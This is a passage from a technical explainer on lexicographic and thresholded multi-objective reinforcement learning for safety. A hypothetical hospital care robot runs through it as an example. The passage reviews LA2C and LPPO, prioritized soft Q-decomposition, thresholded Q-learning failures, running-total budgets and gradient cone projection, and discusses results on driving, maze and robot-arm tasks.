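where β₁ and β₂ are the learning rates for safety and the task, and λ is the multiplier. The theory requires β₂ to become vanishingly small compared with β₁, so this weight grows without limit. With deliveries minus half the robot losses as the second goal, it will eventually pass the 385 at which the care robot starts to wait for a clear corridor. On the crowded ward it will pass 685, without anyone having to recalculate it. But the weight is finite at every moment of training, so a robot whose training stops early still has an exchange rate between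 injuries and deliveries, and its designer may not know what it is.

Skalse and colleagues build lexicographic versions of two ordinary learning algorithms, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and PPO, and call them LA2C and LPPO. If the ordinary algorithm finds the best policy for one reward, the lexicographic version finds the best policy for the ranked goals, up to an error that depends on how well the networks can represent policies and values. This convergence guarantee also requires bounded rewards, a policy that varies smoothly with its parameters, and value estimates that converge for any fixed policy.

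LA2C is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. If the care robot gets stuck at passing slowly, it will record 0.002 as the lowest harm it can reach and go on to improve deliveries from there. Skalse and colleagues prove that LPPO converges to within some error of the global optimum, and that this error vanishes as its two-layer networks become infinitely wide.

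One step in the proof looks doubtful. It assumes that if none of the goals has misleading local optima on its own, a weighted sum of them has none either, which isn't true of functions in general. The conclusion should still hold when all the goals have the same discount factor, because a weighted sum of their rewards is then itself a reward, and the ordinary algorithm's guarantee applies to it.

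### Three simulated tests

Skalse and colleagues tested LA2C, LPPO and a neural-network version of the value-based algorithm, which they call LDQN, on three simulated tasks with two goals each. The lexicographic learners had to minimise cost first and then maximise reward. The rivals had limits instead:

| Task | Reward | Cost | Cost limit for the rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe: balance a pole on a cart | More the higher the pole | Leaving a safe region | 10 |
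| GridNav: cross a large grid | Reaching the goal quickly | Entering an unsafe square | 5 |
| Intersection: drive through dense traffic | 10 for arriving | 1 per collision | 1 |

The limits applied differently to each of the comparison algorithms. Reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO) had to keep the expected cost within the limit, AproPO had to keep both the cost and the reward within set ranges, and VaR_AC had to keep the cost below the limit with a probability of at least 95%. Every algorithm ran ten times on every task.

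On CartSafe, all the learners except VaR_AC became quite safe. LDQN earned the most reward of the safe ones, about as much as ordinary learners that ignored the cost. LA2C and LPPO kept the cost lower but earned less. Putting safety first doesn't require this loss of reward, because CartSafe allows policies that earn high reward and never leave the safe region. Plots of the learned behaviour show LDQN sometimes leaving that region and LA2C and LPPO staying inside it with little reward, so none of the three had fully solved the problem.

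On GridNav, LDQN was the safest but earned no reward, and the plots show it staying near its starting square. LA2C, LPPO, RCPO and VaR_AC were about equally safe. LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward, VaR_AC earned a fairly high reward and RCPO a low one. AproPO did badly on both safety and reward.

LDQN may have failed to learn the way to the goal, or it may have correctly learned to stay near the start. At each step, the simulation moves the agent in a random direction with probability 0.1, so any route near an unsafe square carries some risk. If staying near the start is even slightly safer than every route to the goal, the strict order requires the agent to stay, as with the care robot when D's harm falls to 0.00099. LA2C and LPPO would then have earned their reward by not fully enforcing that order. The lowest cost that any policy could reach would settle the question, but the paper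 doesn't report it.

The limits also make the comparison uneven. On GridNav, a competing algorithm meets its limit at a cost of 5, while a lexicographic learner should reduce the cost further if it can. On Intersection, RCPO could average one collision per drive and still meet its limit, so training gave it little incentive to avoid collisions.

Skalse and colleagues also varied LDQN's tolerance on CartSafe from 0 to 1 and found that its performance changed fairly gradually. This is somewhat reassuring for a designer who can't work out the right value, although the care robot, with only four policies to choose from, switches abruptly between them as the tolerance changes. In random test problems with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of goals, so adding a third goal should be practical.

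### Did the drivers fail gracefully?

On Intersection, every algorithm had about as many collisions as a car choosing actions at random. The algorithms still learned to reach the destination more often, and LA2C and RCPO did so about as well as learners that ignored collisions. Skalse and colleagues conclude that when the first goal is too difficult, their algorithms "fail gracefully" by improving the second.

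This description is defensible. If the car cannot affect the number of collisions, giving up on the journey protects nobody, and under a strict order the agent is supposed to pursue the next goal when its options tie on the first. An agent given a limit it cannot meet can do much worse, because its training may collapse. The lexicographic learners did something useful without causing noticeably more harm than random driving.

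But the experiment shows only that these algorithms, with these networks and this much training, didn't learn to avoid collisions, which may have been avoidable. The paper gives no collision rate for a cautious driver or for a car that waits at the edge of the intersection. If either has fewer collisions, the algorithms improved the lower-priority goal while doing worse than they could have on the higher-priority one.

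The estimated Q-values for safety are nearly equal both when the actions are equally safe and when the network hasn't learned which are safer, so the algorithm can't tell these situations apart. Suppose the care robot's network has learned only the average harm of its four policies, 0.006, and gives that estimate for each of them. All four pass the safety filter, and the robot chooses C because it delivers the most. Its true harm is then 0.020, more than three times that of a robot choosing at random and twenty times that of one waiting for a clear corridor. The Intersection learners ended up no worse than random, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

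"Fail gracefully" is therefore a fair description of the learning, which didn't break down, but not of the driving. Engineers usually expect a machine that fails gracefully to move to a safe state, such as pulling over, whereas these cars became better at getting through traffic they couldn't handle safely. Before using such a learner in a hospital, a designer could compare the harm it causes with the harm caused by a robot that waits or stays parked. If the learner doesn't cause less harm, the designer should keep it out of the corridor, however many deliveries it makes.

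### From a list of actions to a moving arm

The value-based filter has to check every action, which works for a choice between waiting and driving on but not for a robot arm whose joints can move at any speed. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, extended the filter to continuous actions. For each higher goal i, they define an indicator c_i(s, a), which is 1 if the action's Q-value is within a set margin ε_i of the best and 0 otherwise. With n goals, the combined Q-value is

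Q(s, a) = ln c₁(s, a) + … + ln c_{n−1}(s, a) + Q_n(s, a).

Since ln 1 is 0 and ln 0 counts as minus infinity, the sum equals the Q-value for the lowest goal if every higher goal permits the action, and minus infinity otherwise. The robot picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of this sum, so it never picks a forbidden action. The infinite penalty applies only to actions worse than the best available one by more than the margin, so at least one action is always permitted, which an infinite penalty on every injury would not guarantee.

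The robot still has to find permitted actions among infinitely many. Rietz and colleagues train a policy for each goal with a method that rewards variety as well as success, so the safety policy covers many actions that are almost equally safe. The robot draws candidates from the policies it has already learned, rejects those that fail the test for a higher-priority goal, and chooses among the rest according to the lower-priority goal.

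They first trained the goals separately, which lets a designer reuse a solution in a new combination. In one simulation, an agent had to reach the top of an area while avoiding an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. When they combined the two solutions without further training, the agent never hit the obstacle but sometimes got stuck inside the U. It had learned the value of heading for the top without the filter, as if it could pass through the obstacle. Further training with the filter corrected this, even when the agent used only old data and discarded the steps the filter would have forbidden.

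In comparisons on the same task, only prioritized soft Q-decomposition kept collisions at zero while learning to reach the goal. PPO that had first been trained to avoid the obstacle didn't keep avoiding it while also learning to reach the goal. Some of the other methods got more reward by driving through the obstacle. In another test, a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm with nine-dimensional actions learned to reach a target while staying out of a forbidden block of space. A method that added the two Q-functions moved the arm through the block.

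This all depends on the estimated Q-values. If the network underestimates the danger of an action, the action passes the filter and receives no penalty. The designer also has to choose the margins by hand. Rietz and colleagues suggest looking at the Q-values in a few important states and setting the margin to exclude unwanted actions, which is practical only if the designer can recognise those states and actions.

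Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, argue that the method can fail when the goals' Q-values differ in scale. Rietz and colleagues describe lexicographic tasks as insensitive to the scale of the rewards, which is true of the ranking but not of the margins. If a designer switches from counting injuries per trip to counting them per thousand trips and leaves the margin unchanged, the filter becomes a thousand times stricter. Qiu and colleagues also object that LPPO's thresholds need repeated tuning to the scale of the rewards, and they adjust the direction of each learning step instead.

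### Known models, social norms and recorded data

A robot that already has a model of its surroundings can apply the filter by calculation instead of trial and error. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) computes the Q-values for the top goal, keeps every action within a small margin of the best, and moves on to the next goal. The top goal is typically to minimize the worst single cost on the route, not the total. A robot that plans this way would accept many mild disturbances to avoid one serious one.

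*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the same order for social norms. The agent first minimises the expected number of violations, then its departures from norms that other considerations have overridden, and only then pursues its reward. Every violation counts equally, so at the top level the agent treats two minor violations as worse than one serious one, unless the designer gives serious violations their own level.

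With either of these methods, the robot still has to learn the dangers somehow. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, train a policy entirely on recorded data, so training involves no experiments that could injure someone. The policy has to stay close to the recorded behaviour, because the learner has no reliable estimates for actions that nobody tried. The method lowers the expected cost first and then raises the reward, and it can handle several costs in rank order. It penalises overestimates and underestimates of cost differently, to guard against estimates that are too low. Yang and colleagues report fewer violations and better task performance than constraint-based methods on a public set of recorded tasks.

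They also prove how much data their method needs, and credit Xue and colleagues with the first such result for lexicographic learning. In that earlier result, the data needed grows roughly with the fourth power of episode length and the inverse square of the permitted error. Doubling the episode length therefore takes about 16 times as much data, and halving the error takes about four times as much.

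Unlike the other algorithms, *LexiSafe* does not enforce a strict order, because when it raises the reward it accepts any policy whose expected cost is within a fixed budget, even if the first phase found a safer one. With a budget of 0.005, the care robot's optimal policy is again to pass slowly on five trips in six and quickly on the sixth, which causes five times as many injuries as waiting for a clear corridor.

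## Thresholded priority: how the learner misses its goal or overspends its risk

A robot that ranks its goals in a strict order can never treat safety as good enough, so a tiny difference in harm can determine what it does. Thresholded ordering avoids this by setting a "good enough" level for every goal except the last.

### Clip the values, then compare them

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea to reinforcement learning with the example of a hungry donkey standing halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one, someone may steal the other, so a donkey that puts preventing theft first stays where it is and starves. A sensible compromise is to count food only up to a critical level, the amount the donkey needs to survive. All policies that keep it alive then tie on food, and the donkey chooses the one with the fewest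 thefts.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give the comparison for K goals. Let u and v be the values of two policies, listed by rank, with higher values better, and let τ_i be the threshold for goal i. Then u beats v if, for some goal i,

u_j ≥ min(v_j, τ_j) for every j < i, and min(u_i, τ_i) > min(v_i, τ_i).

The last goal has no threshold, so for i = K the second condition is u_K > v_K. In practice, we replace every value above its threshold with the threshold and compare the two lists lexicographically. Harm should be low, so we use minus the harm as its value. With a harm threshold of 0.005, harms of 0.001 and 0.005 count as equally safe.

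### The care robot under thresholds

The care robot has thresholds for harm and delivery, and robot loss comes last without one. Choosing among its four policies gives these answers:

| Harm threshold | Delivery threshold | Policies that reach the harm threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.9 | A, B, D | B: pass slowly |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | A, B, D | D: stay on the charger |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | all four | C: pass fast |
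| 0.001 | 0.9 | A, D | A: wait for a clear corridor |
| 0.0005 | 0.9 | none | A: wait for a clear corridor |

With thresholds of 0.005 for harm and 0.9 for delivery, C fails because its harm is 0.020. Of the other three, only B delivers on at least 90% of trips, so robot loss doesn't affect the choice. Lowering the delivery threshold to 0.05 makes A, B and D tie on delivery. The choice then depends on robot loss, and the robot that never leaves its charger wins. A manager who set 0.05 as a bare minimum, expecting the robot to do better, gets medicine on one trip in ten. Any delivery threshold above 0.10 would have led to B.

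No policy meets a harm threshold of 0.0005, so a constrained MDP with that limit has no solution. The thresholded order still selects a policy, because clipping leaves values that miss the threshold unchanged and policies can still be compared on harm. A and D tie for the lowest harm at 0.001, and A ranks first because it makes more deliveries.

An attainable threshold also removes the strict order's jump. If D's harm falls to 0.00099, a robot with a harm threshold of 0.005 carries on as before, whereas under a strict order it would go to the charger. With the unattainable threshold of 0.0005, the jump returns. Thresholds also create a new jump at the threshold itself. If B's harm rose from 0.0050 to 0.0051, B would be ruled out and deliveries would fall from 95% of trips to 60%.

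The first row changes if the robot may choose between policies at random. It can then reduce robot losses by passing slowly on about 76% of trips, passing fast on 17% and staying on the charger for the other 7%. Compared with B, this avoids about five robot losses per thousand trips, but it makes 50 fewer deliveries and injures three more people. The order permits the lowest-ranked goal to improve while both goals above it get worse, because harm and delivery are still at their thresholds.

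Thresholds can also reduce the effect of a mistake in the ranking. Gábor and colleagues mention Asimov's laws as an example of ordered criteria, but they put the robot's self-defence ahead of serving people, which reverses his second and third laws. Under a strict order, that reversal keeps the care robot on its charger. With a harm threshold of 0.005, a loss threshold of 0.05 and delivery last, B and D both meet the thresholds, and the robot chooses B.

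### Thresholds and slack

Slack defines "good enough" relative to the best attainable value, while a threshold sets a fixed level. Someone who has to catch a train in 30 minutes has a threshold, since any route that takes 30 minutes or less will do. Someone who accepts a route up to 20% slower than the fastest, in return for a nicer view, has slack. If roadworks stretch the fastest route to 35 minutes, no route meets the first traveller's threshold and they have to take the fastest one, while the second traveller can still choose a scenic route that takes 42 minutes.

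Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, added slack to lexicographic planning because a strict order forbids taking even a minimal risk for a large saving in cost. They also let the order depend on the state. In their example, a car that can drive itself only on some roads gives those roads priority, with no slack, when the driver is tired, but puts travel time first when the driver is alert, perhaps with some slack so that the route can include more self-driving roads. A hospital could use the same method to rank a robot's charging above its deliveries when the battery is nearly empty, while keeping human safety first in every state.

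A harm threshold allows the most avoidable harm where safety is easy to achieve, while slack allows the same increase over the safest policy everywhere, even where patients are already at most risk. Suppose the threshold is 0.005 and the slack is 0.001. On a quiet ward where the safest policy has a harm of 0.0001, the threshold allows 50 times that, while the slack allows a total of 0.0011. On a dangerous ward where the safest policy has a harm of 0.008, no policy meets the threshold, so the threshold rule requires the robot to be as safe as it can. The slack still allows a harm of 0.009.

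A designer needs some idea of what is achievable before setting a threshold. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) mentions two ways to get it. The designer can train with weighted sums first to see what values they produce, or adjust the thresholds during training according to past performance. The second is risky for human safety because a robot that has done badly would get a looser standard.

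Slack avoids this problem, but small concessions at every step add up, as described for tolerances. To keep the total loss within δ, Wray and colleagues limit each action's loss to (1 − γ)δ. Tercan and Prabhu object that slack this small usually leaves no room for the trade-offs the user wanted. They also cite Pineda and colleagues, who later found that larger slack can be useful in practice, although it loses the guarantee.

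### Slack in simulated traffic

Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started from thresholds and ended up with slack. Their simulated car had four goals, in this order:

1. Avoid impossible lane changes, such as moving left where there is no left lane.
2. Avoid collisions.
3. Follow traffic rules about yielding and turning from the correct lane.
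4. Drive fast and comfortably.

Fixed rules handled the first and last goals, and neural networks learned the Q-values for the other two. At each step, the car kept the actions whose safety value was within a slack of 0.2 of the best, then narrowed those by the same test on their traffic-rule values. A collision scored −1, as did coming within three seconds of one while the gap was still closing. Li and Czarnecki adjusted the safety slack by hand before the final tests.

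They compared the ranked learner with one that used a weighted sum, and with a ranked learner that estimated the danger from each nearby vehicle separately and used the worst estimate. On 1,000 random drives through an intersection, the violation rates were:

| Learner | Collisions | Failures to yield | Wrong turning lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked with slack | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
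| Ranked with slack, danger estimated per vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The weighted sum did far worse, though Li and Czarnecki acknowledge that better weights may exist but may be hard to find. The two ranked learners put the goals in the same order, but one had a third as many collisions as the other because it estimated danger better. Even the best learner crashed on about one drive in 28, so ranking safety near the top did not make the car safe.

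The slack guarantees little here, because giving up 0.2 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, could add up to a loss of 2, which is worse than a collision that is certain to happen.

### Why thresholds break Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning rests on the Bellman equation, which computes an action's value from the immediate reward and the best value available in the next state. Gábor and colleagues adapted it by clipping every value at its threshold:

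Q_i(s, a) ← min(τ_i, r_i + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q_i(s′, a′)).

As in strict lexicographic Q-learning, the robot filters its actions in rank order, and the maximum covers only the actions that the higher goals permit. Here, though, all actions that reach the threshold tie.

Clipping can make the learner undervalue an action when the next state is uncertain. Suppose the threshold is 10 deliveries a day, and an action leads with equal probability to a day with 20 deliveries or a day with none. The action averages 10 deliveries, which meets the threshold. But the learner has clipped the good day's value to 10, so it averages 10 and 0 and values the action at 5, well below the threshold. Gábor and colleagues recognise that their equation gives only a lower bound on the true value and can miss the best policies.

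Li and Czarnecki point out that errors in a neural network make this worse. Clipping cuts off overestimates but keeps underestimates, so the errors no longer cancel. With a harm threshold of 0.005 and γ = 0.99, overestimating the danger in the next state by little more than 0.00005 can push a safe action below its threshold.

An alternative is to learn the unclipped Q-values and apply the threshold or slack only when choosing an action. Li and Czarnecki do this with slack, and *gTLO* (2022) does it with thresholds. However, *gTLO* notes that its update for each goal assumes the next action will be the best one for that goal alone. The robot often acts differently, because once several actions are safe enough, it picks the one that is best for the task, which may be the least safe of them. The Q-value for safety therefore overestimates how safely the robot in the corridor will act.

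The Bellman equation assumes that the robot keeps maximising a goal, so it no longer holds when the robot stops at a threshold. Li and Czarnecki warn that thresholded Q-learning can miss a threshold even if another policy would reach it from every state, and that the learned policy can be arbitrarily bad. They consider the method suitable only for problems that tolerate small local mistakes.

### A robot that never arrives

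Tercan and Prabhu demonstrate one such failure in a small maze. The goal is two squares above the start, with a bad square in between, and a detour around the bad square takes four steps. The agent's first objective is to reach the goal, where it receives a reward of 1, and its second is to avoid bad squares. The obvious solution is the detour.

Suppose the threshold for the first goal is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Only the final step into the goal square is worth 1. At the start, going straight up is worth 0.99 and beginning the detour is worth about 0.97, so neither reaches the threshold. The learner therefore keeps trying to improve the first goal and takes the shortest route, which crosses the bad square. It ignores the second goal until the last step.

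Without discounting, every action has a value of 1 on the first objective, reaching the goal, because the agent could still get there afterwards. Every action therefore passes the threshold, and the agent chooses by the second objective, avoiding bad squares. Standing still on a harmless square does this perfectly, so the agent has no reason ever to go to the goal. The Q-value of waiting stays at 1 because it is always calculated as if the agent will set off on the next step.

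A threshold of 0.97 with discounting fails in the same way. It allows the detour, but when the agent is beside the goal, bumping into the wall has a value of 0.99, which also meets the threshold, so the agent can stay there forever.

Slack works no better. To permit the detour at the start, it must be at least γ(1 − γ²), which is about 0.0197 at γ = 0.99. To make the agent enter the goal instead of waiting next to it, the slack must be below 1 − γ, which is 0.01. Both conditions hold only if γ is below about 0.62. A discount factor that low is useless for most robots because it reduces a reward ten steps away to less than 1% of its value.

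According to Tercan and Prabhu, earlier experiments missed this problem because their second goal was to finish quickly, which pushes the agent towards the end even when the first goal no longer does. The care robot has no such incentive, since its task is rewarded on delivery and its next goal is self-maintenance, which is easiest to achieve on the charger. With a delivery threshold of 0.9 and no discounting, the robot can sit there all day because delivering the medicine a minute later always appears to meet the threshold. The correct answer is still B, so the fault is in the learning algorithm rather than the thresholds.

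With a uniform threshold or slack, the designer also cannot specify which detours are worth the time. In a longer maze, two rows carry a serious penalty and two carry a milder one, and avoiding each row takes two extra steps. A reasonable policy would go around the serious rows and cross the mild ones. But values rise as the agent approaches the goal, so a threshold low enough to permit the first detour permits all the later ones. With slack, permitting the last detour permits all the earlier ones. Either way, the agent avoids the mild rows too.

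Tercan and Prabhu tried to repair the algorithm by computing the first goal's values from the action the agent would actually choose based on the second goal. This corrects the overestimated value of waiting but creates a cycle. When the estimated value of waiting meets the threshold, the agent waits, and the estimate starts to fall. Once it drops below the threshold, the agent goes to the goal instead, and the estimate recovers. A buffer can stop the policy from switching back and forth, but the final policy then depends on the learner's initial values. They then propose adjusting the policy directly instead of learning Q-values.

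### Risk already spent

The maze gives its main reward only at the end. When reward for the top goal accumulates along the way, thresholded Q-learning fails for a different reason. The learner cannot account for rewards it has already received, a limitation that Tercan and Prabhu credit Vamplew and colleagues (2011) with finding. Vamplew and colleagues also found that thresholds can clearly outperform weighted sums when most of the good compromises are ones that no weight selects.

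Suppose the hospital allows the care robot 10 units of exposure per trip, where a unit is one second within half a metre of a patient. The robot has already used 8, and squeezing past a group of visitors would add 6 more. A Q-value covers only what happens from now on, so the robot compares 6 with the threshold of 10 and allows the action. Total exposure reaches 14. At the next corner the robot again compares only future exposure with 10, so on a long enough trip it could exceed the limit by any amount.

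The same mistake can make a robot keep pursuing its task after it has met its goal. Suppose it needs 10 deliveries a day and has made 9. A learner that compares only future deliveries with 10, ignoring those already made, will treat the task as unfinished even after the next delivery and keep putting deliveries ahead of battery upkeep.

Chance adds a further difficulty. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) examines failures that arise because Q-learning makes each decision locally, from the current state, and because its value estimates are noisy. For example, suppose local decisions guide a care robot whose harm must average no more than 0.005 per trip. Half of its trips lead to a crowded corridor, where the lowest possible harm is 0.008, and half to an emptier one, where it can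 choose any harm from 0 upwards. In the crowded corridor the robot cannot meet the threshold, so it keeps harm to the minimum of 0.008. In the emptier one it uses the full 0.005 to deliver more. Its average harm is therefore 0.0065, although it could have met the threshold by keeping to 0.002 in the emptier corridor.

### Carrying the running total

Tercan and Prabhu propose adding the costs already incurred to the robot's state. The state "at the corner by room 12", for example, becomes "at the corner by room 12, with 8 units used". This restores the Markov property, because the state now contains everything from the past that matters for the budget.

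They illustrate this with a driver whose company refunds road tolls up to a budget. The driver has no reason to save money within the budget and simply wants to end the trip in the most pleasant city. In the new MDP, each state records the car's location and the money left. The reward comes only at the end:

- If the driver has stayed within the budget, the reward is the pleasure of being in that city, which is always positive.
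- If not, the reward is −λ times the overspend, where λ is a positive number.

Every trip within the budget now ranks above every trip that exceeds it. Trips within the budget rank by how pleasant they are, and the rest rank by how little they overspend. Since this is an ordinary MDP with a single reward, standard Q-learning and its convergence proof apply. If the care robot has used 8 units, it has 2 left, so an action that uses 6 more leads to a penalty.

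The repair requires more computation. If the robot has 1,000 ordinary states and counts exposure in whole units from 0 to 20, it needs 21,000 states. Adding a second running total with as many levels raises this to 441,000, and the robot has to learn about every state it may visit. Training can also stall. Until the robot learns to stay within its budget, it is penalized whenever a trip ends but not while the trip continues, so it may learn to avoid finishing its trips.

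A less obvious drawback is that uncertain outcomes bring back an exchange rate between risk and task reward. Tercan and Prabhu prove that the new reward ranks completed trips in the right order, but a learner maximises the average over trips. Suppose a prompt delivery is worth 10, a late one 6, and λ is 1. A fast route delivers promptly within the risk budget on nine trips in ten and exceeds the budget by 2 units on the tenth. Its average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8, which beats the 6 from a slow route that always stays within the budget. The robot will choose the slow route only if λ exceeds 15. The designer needs the probabilities to work this out, just as with the weight w.

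Exposure is easy to count, but the chance of injury is harder to track, because the running total of injuries stays at zero until someone is hurt, however recklessly the robot has driven. To keep track of a risk budget of 0.005, the robot would have to add up the estimated risks of its past actions, so the approximation error would enter the state as well.

### From thresholds to a series of limits

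A thresholded problem can also be solved without thresholded Q-learning. If some policy meets all the thresholds at once, their order doesn't affect the answer, so each threshold is just a limit and the problem is a CMDP.

Tercan and Prabhu therefore suggest finding the longest list of top-ranked thresholds that a single policy can meet. The designer adds thresholds in order of importance until the constraints become infeasible. With K goals, the number of CMDPs to solve grows in proportion to K. A binary search over the list requires solving fewer.

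The definition also requires the robot to get as close as it can to a threshold it cannot reach. A learner can meet this requirement by optimising the goals one at a time in rank order, as the strict policy learner does, but using each goal's threshold as its limit if the threshold is attainable, and the best attainable value if it isn't.

This method solves one problem per goal. The first has no limits, so K goals take one ordinary MDP followed by at most K − 1 CMDPs. Suppose the care robot must use one of the four policies. With thresholds of 0.005 for harm and 0.9 for delivery, the limits equal the thresholds and the method selects B. With a harm threshold of 0.0005, the harm limit becomes 0.001. The best delivery rate within that limit is 0.60, which becomes the delivery limit, and the method selects A.

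The same procedure resolves the conflict that left a CMDP without a solution, where the hospital wanted harm of at most 0.001, delivery of at least 0.5 and robot loss of at most 0.05. If the designer ranks the goals in that order, the first two become limits, and a robot that may randomise ends up with the same mix of A and D as when only the harm limit was hard. The robot misses only its lowest-ranked target, the one for robot loss, whichever unit the designer uses to count injuries.

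The formulations can be compared by their thresholds. A CMDP corresponds to thresholds that one policy can meet together, followed by a last goal with no threshold. A strict order sets every threshold at or beyond the best attainable value. Slack on a policy's total value sets the threshold a fixed distance below that best value, so some policy always reaches it. Wray and colleagues describe CMDPs as potentially more general than their model, which they defend as a good compromise between what a designer can express and how hard the problem is to solve.

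The reduction also carries over the weaknesses of CMDPs, including the incentive to use up the whole harm allowance. If a threshold is out of reach, no policy can do better than the new limit, so a learner may need a small tolerance, as under a strict order.

In practice, the hardest part is deciding that a threshold is out of reach. Tercan and Prabhu warn that it may be impossible to tell an unsolvable problem from one that is taking a long time to learn. If the care robot's training stalls at a harm of 0.008 and the engineers mistake that for the lowest harm it can reach, 0.008 becomes the limit, even though the robot could have met the threshold of 0.005 by waiting for a clear corridor.

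## Protecting the higher goals while a neural network trains

Adjusting the policy directly avoids the trouble that thresholds cause for Q-learning, but a training step that improves deliveries can undo what the network has learned about safety. This happens because one neural network controls everything the robot does, so the same parameters determine how carefully it passes patients and how quickly it delivers medicine. A Lagrange multiplier corrects the problem only after harm has risen, which is one reason the level of harm tends to swing around its target. Several newer methods instead check each training step before applying it and remove the part that would make a higher goal worse.

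### An older answer from robot control

Engineers ranked robots' goals long before they trained robots with neural networks. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical solution, which lets a lower-ranked task use only movements that do not affect the higher-ranked tasks.

Suppose the care robot is holding a cup to a patient's lips and also needs to back away towards its charger. Its base rolls and its arm extends along the same line, so the hand moves by the sum of the two movements and stays still whenever the arm extends exactly as far as the base retreats. Engineers call the set of all such movements the null space of the higher task. Backing up a metre with the arm still would pull the cup away. The closest movement to that in the null space is to back up half a metre while extending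 the arm half a metre, which brings the robot nearer its charger without moving the cup.

The controller calculates the null space of an arm with several joints from the lengths of the parts and the angles between them, so it needs an exact model of the robot. If the arm extends only 90% as far as the model predicts, the cup in the example moves by 5 cm when it should stay still according to the calculation.

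A learning robot has no model of how its network's thousands of parameters affect the number of injuries, because nobody can write one down. It can only estimate a gradient from trial runs.

### A step that seems to cost nothing

With a gradient for each goal, the learner can apply the same idea to its own parameters. Suppose the care robot's network has only two. The first, x, is how far the robot's speed is above the safest speed, and the second, y, is how far its path strays from the safest path towards the patient. Injuries per thousand trips are

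1 + x² + y².

The robot is now at x = 1 and y = 0, so it causes 2 injuries per thousand trips, as many as policy B. The safety gradient, which points in the direction that reduces injuries fastest, is a = (−2, 0). Let the task gradient be g = (3, 4), so that going faster and passing closer both improve deliveries. Multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding gives −6. The negative result means the gradients conflict, because following g would reduce safety.

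Gradient projection removes the conflicting part:

d = g − (g·a / ‖a‖²) a = (3, 4) + 1.5 × (−2, 0) = (0, 4).

The projected step leaves the speed unchanged and moves the path closer to the patient. To first order, this does not reduce safety, because the path is currently at its safest and a tiny change there makes almost no difference. But training takes finite steps, and with a step size of 0.1, y becomes 0.4 and injuries rise to 2.16.

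Tercan and Prabhu point out that when the higher goal is strictly concave, meaning that its graph curves downwards everywhere, any step in a direction that seems neutral lowers it. Smaller steps help, since a step a tenth as long lowers the goal only a hundredth as much. But ten of them still reduce it by about a tenth as much as the large step, and training a network can take thousands of steps.

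### A margin of a few degrees

Plain projection allows any direction up to 90° away from the safety gradient. Tercan and Prabhu reduce this limit to 90° − Δ, where the designer chooses the margin Δ. The permitted directions form a cone around the safety gradient, and the learner uses the one closest to the task gradient. In the example, a margin of about 11° gives d = (−0.65, 3.27), so the robot slows down a little while it moves closer.

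| Direction of the step | Injuries per thousand trips afterwards | Predicted improvement in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Task gradient | 2.85 | 2.5 |
| Plain projection | 2.16 | 1.6 |
| Cone with a margin of 11° | 1.98 | 1.1 |

The margin makes the step slightly safer than standing still, at the price of less progress on deliveries. It protects safety only up to a certain step length, though. If L is the greatest curvature of the safety goal, the limit is

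2‖a‖ sin Δ / L,

or about 0.39 in the example, where the step is 0.33 long. The limit shrinks with the safety gradient. If the robot were at x = 0.1 instead of 1, it would be only 0.039. At the safest point of all, the gradient is zero and every direction seems harmless, so the cone no longer excludes anything. Projection therefore suits a threshold somewhat below the best attainable safety better than it suits a strict order.

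A margin of Δ also allows for an error of up to about Δ in the estimated direction of the safety gradient. In a first test on two simple formulas, Tercan and Prabhu used a margin of 2°, but the gradients there were exact. They acknowledge that their method may be sensitive to noise in gradients estimated from trial runs.

The full algorithm works down the ranking at every update:

1. It finds the highest goal that hasn't reached its threshold, or takes the last goal if all the others have.
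2. It projects that goal's gradient onto the cone of each higher goal in turn.
3. It checks that the result lies in every cone, and takes the step only if it does.

If a bad step pushes safety below its threshold, safety becomes the highest unmet goal again, and the next step is chosen to improve it without regard for deliveries. Tercan and Prabhu prove that the higher goals never get worse if they are all concave and smooth and the steps are small enough. A neural network's goals are seldom concave, so the proof is only a rough guide to how its training will behave.

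A further setting determines whether the robot can use the rest of its harm allowance. Suppose the harm threshold is 0.005 and training starts from policy A, which waits for a clear corridor and has a harm of 0.001. The threshold is already met, but the cone still rules out any step that raises harm, so the robot keeps waiting and delivers on 60% of trips. Tercan and Prabhu offer an option that ignores the cone of any goal that meets its threshold with more than a chosen buffer to spare. If this option is on and the buffer is zero, the robot can trade safety for deliveries until its harm reaches 0.005. The thresholded order ranks this second result higher. A hospital might well prefer the first, but would get it only because training happened to start from policy A.

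### Seven seeds in ten, and four

Tercan and Prabhu added cone projection to REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that estimates gradients from whole episodes, and tested it on two mazes of the kind that thresholded Q-learning fails to solve. They trained a small network on each maze from ten random seeds and counted a seed as successful if its policy succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes.

In the first maze, avoiding bad squares ranked above finishing quickly, and seven of the ten seeds succeeded. In the second, reaching the goal ranked above avoiding bad squares, and four of the ten succeeded after 4,000 episodes. With so few seeds, the difference could easily be due to chance.

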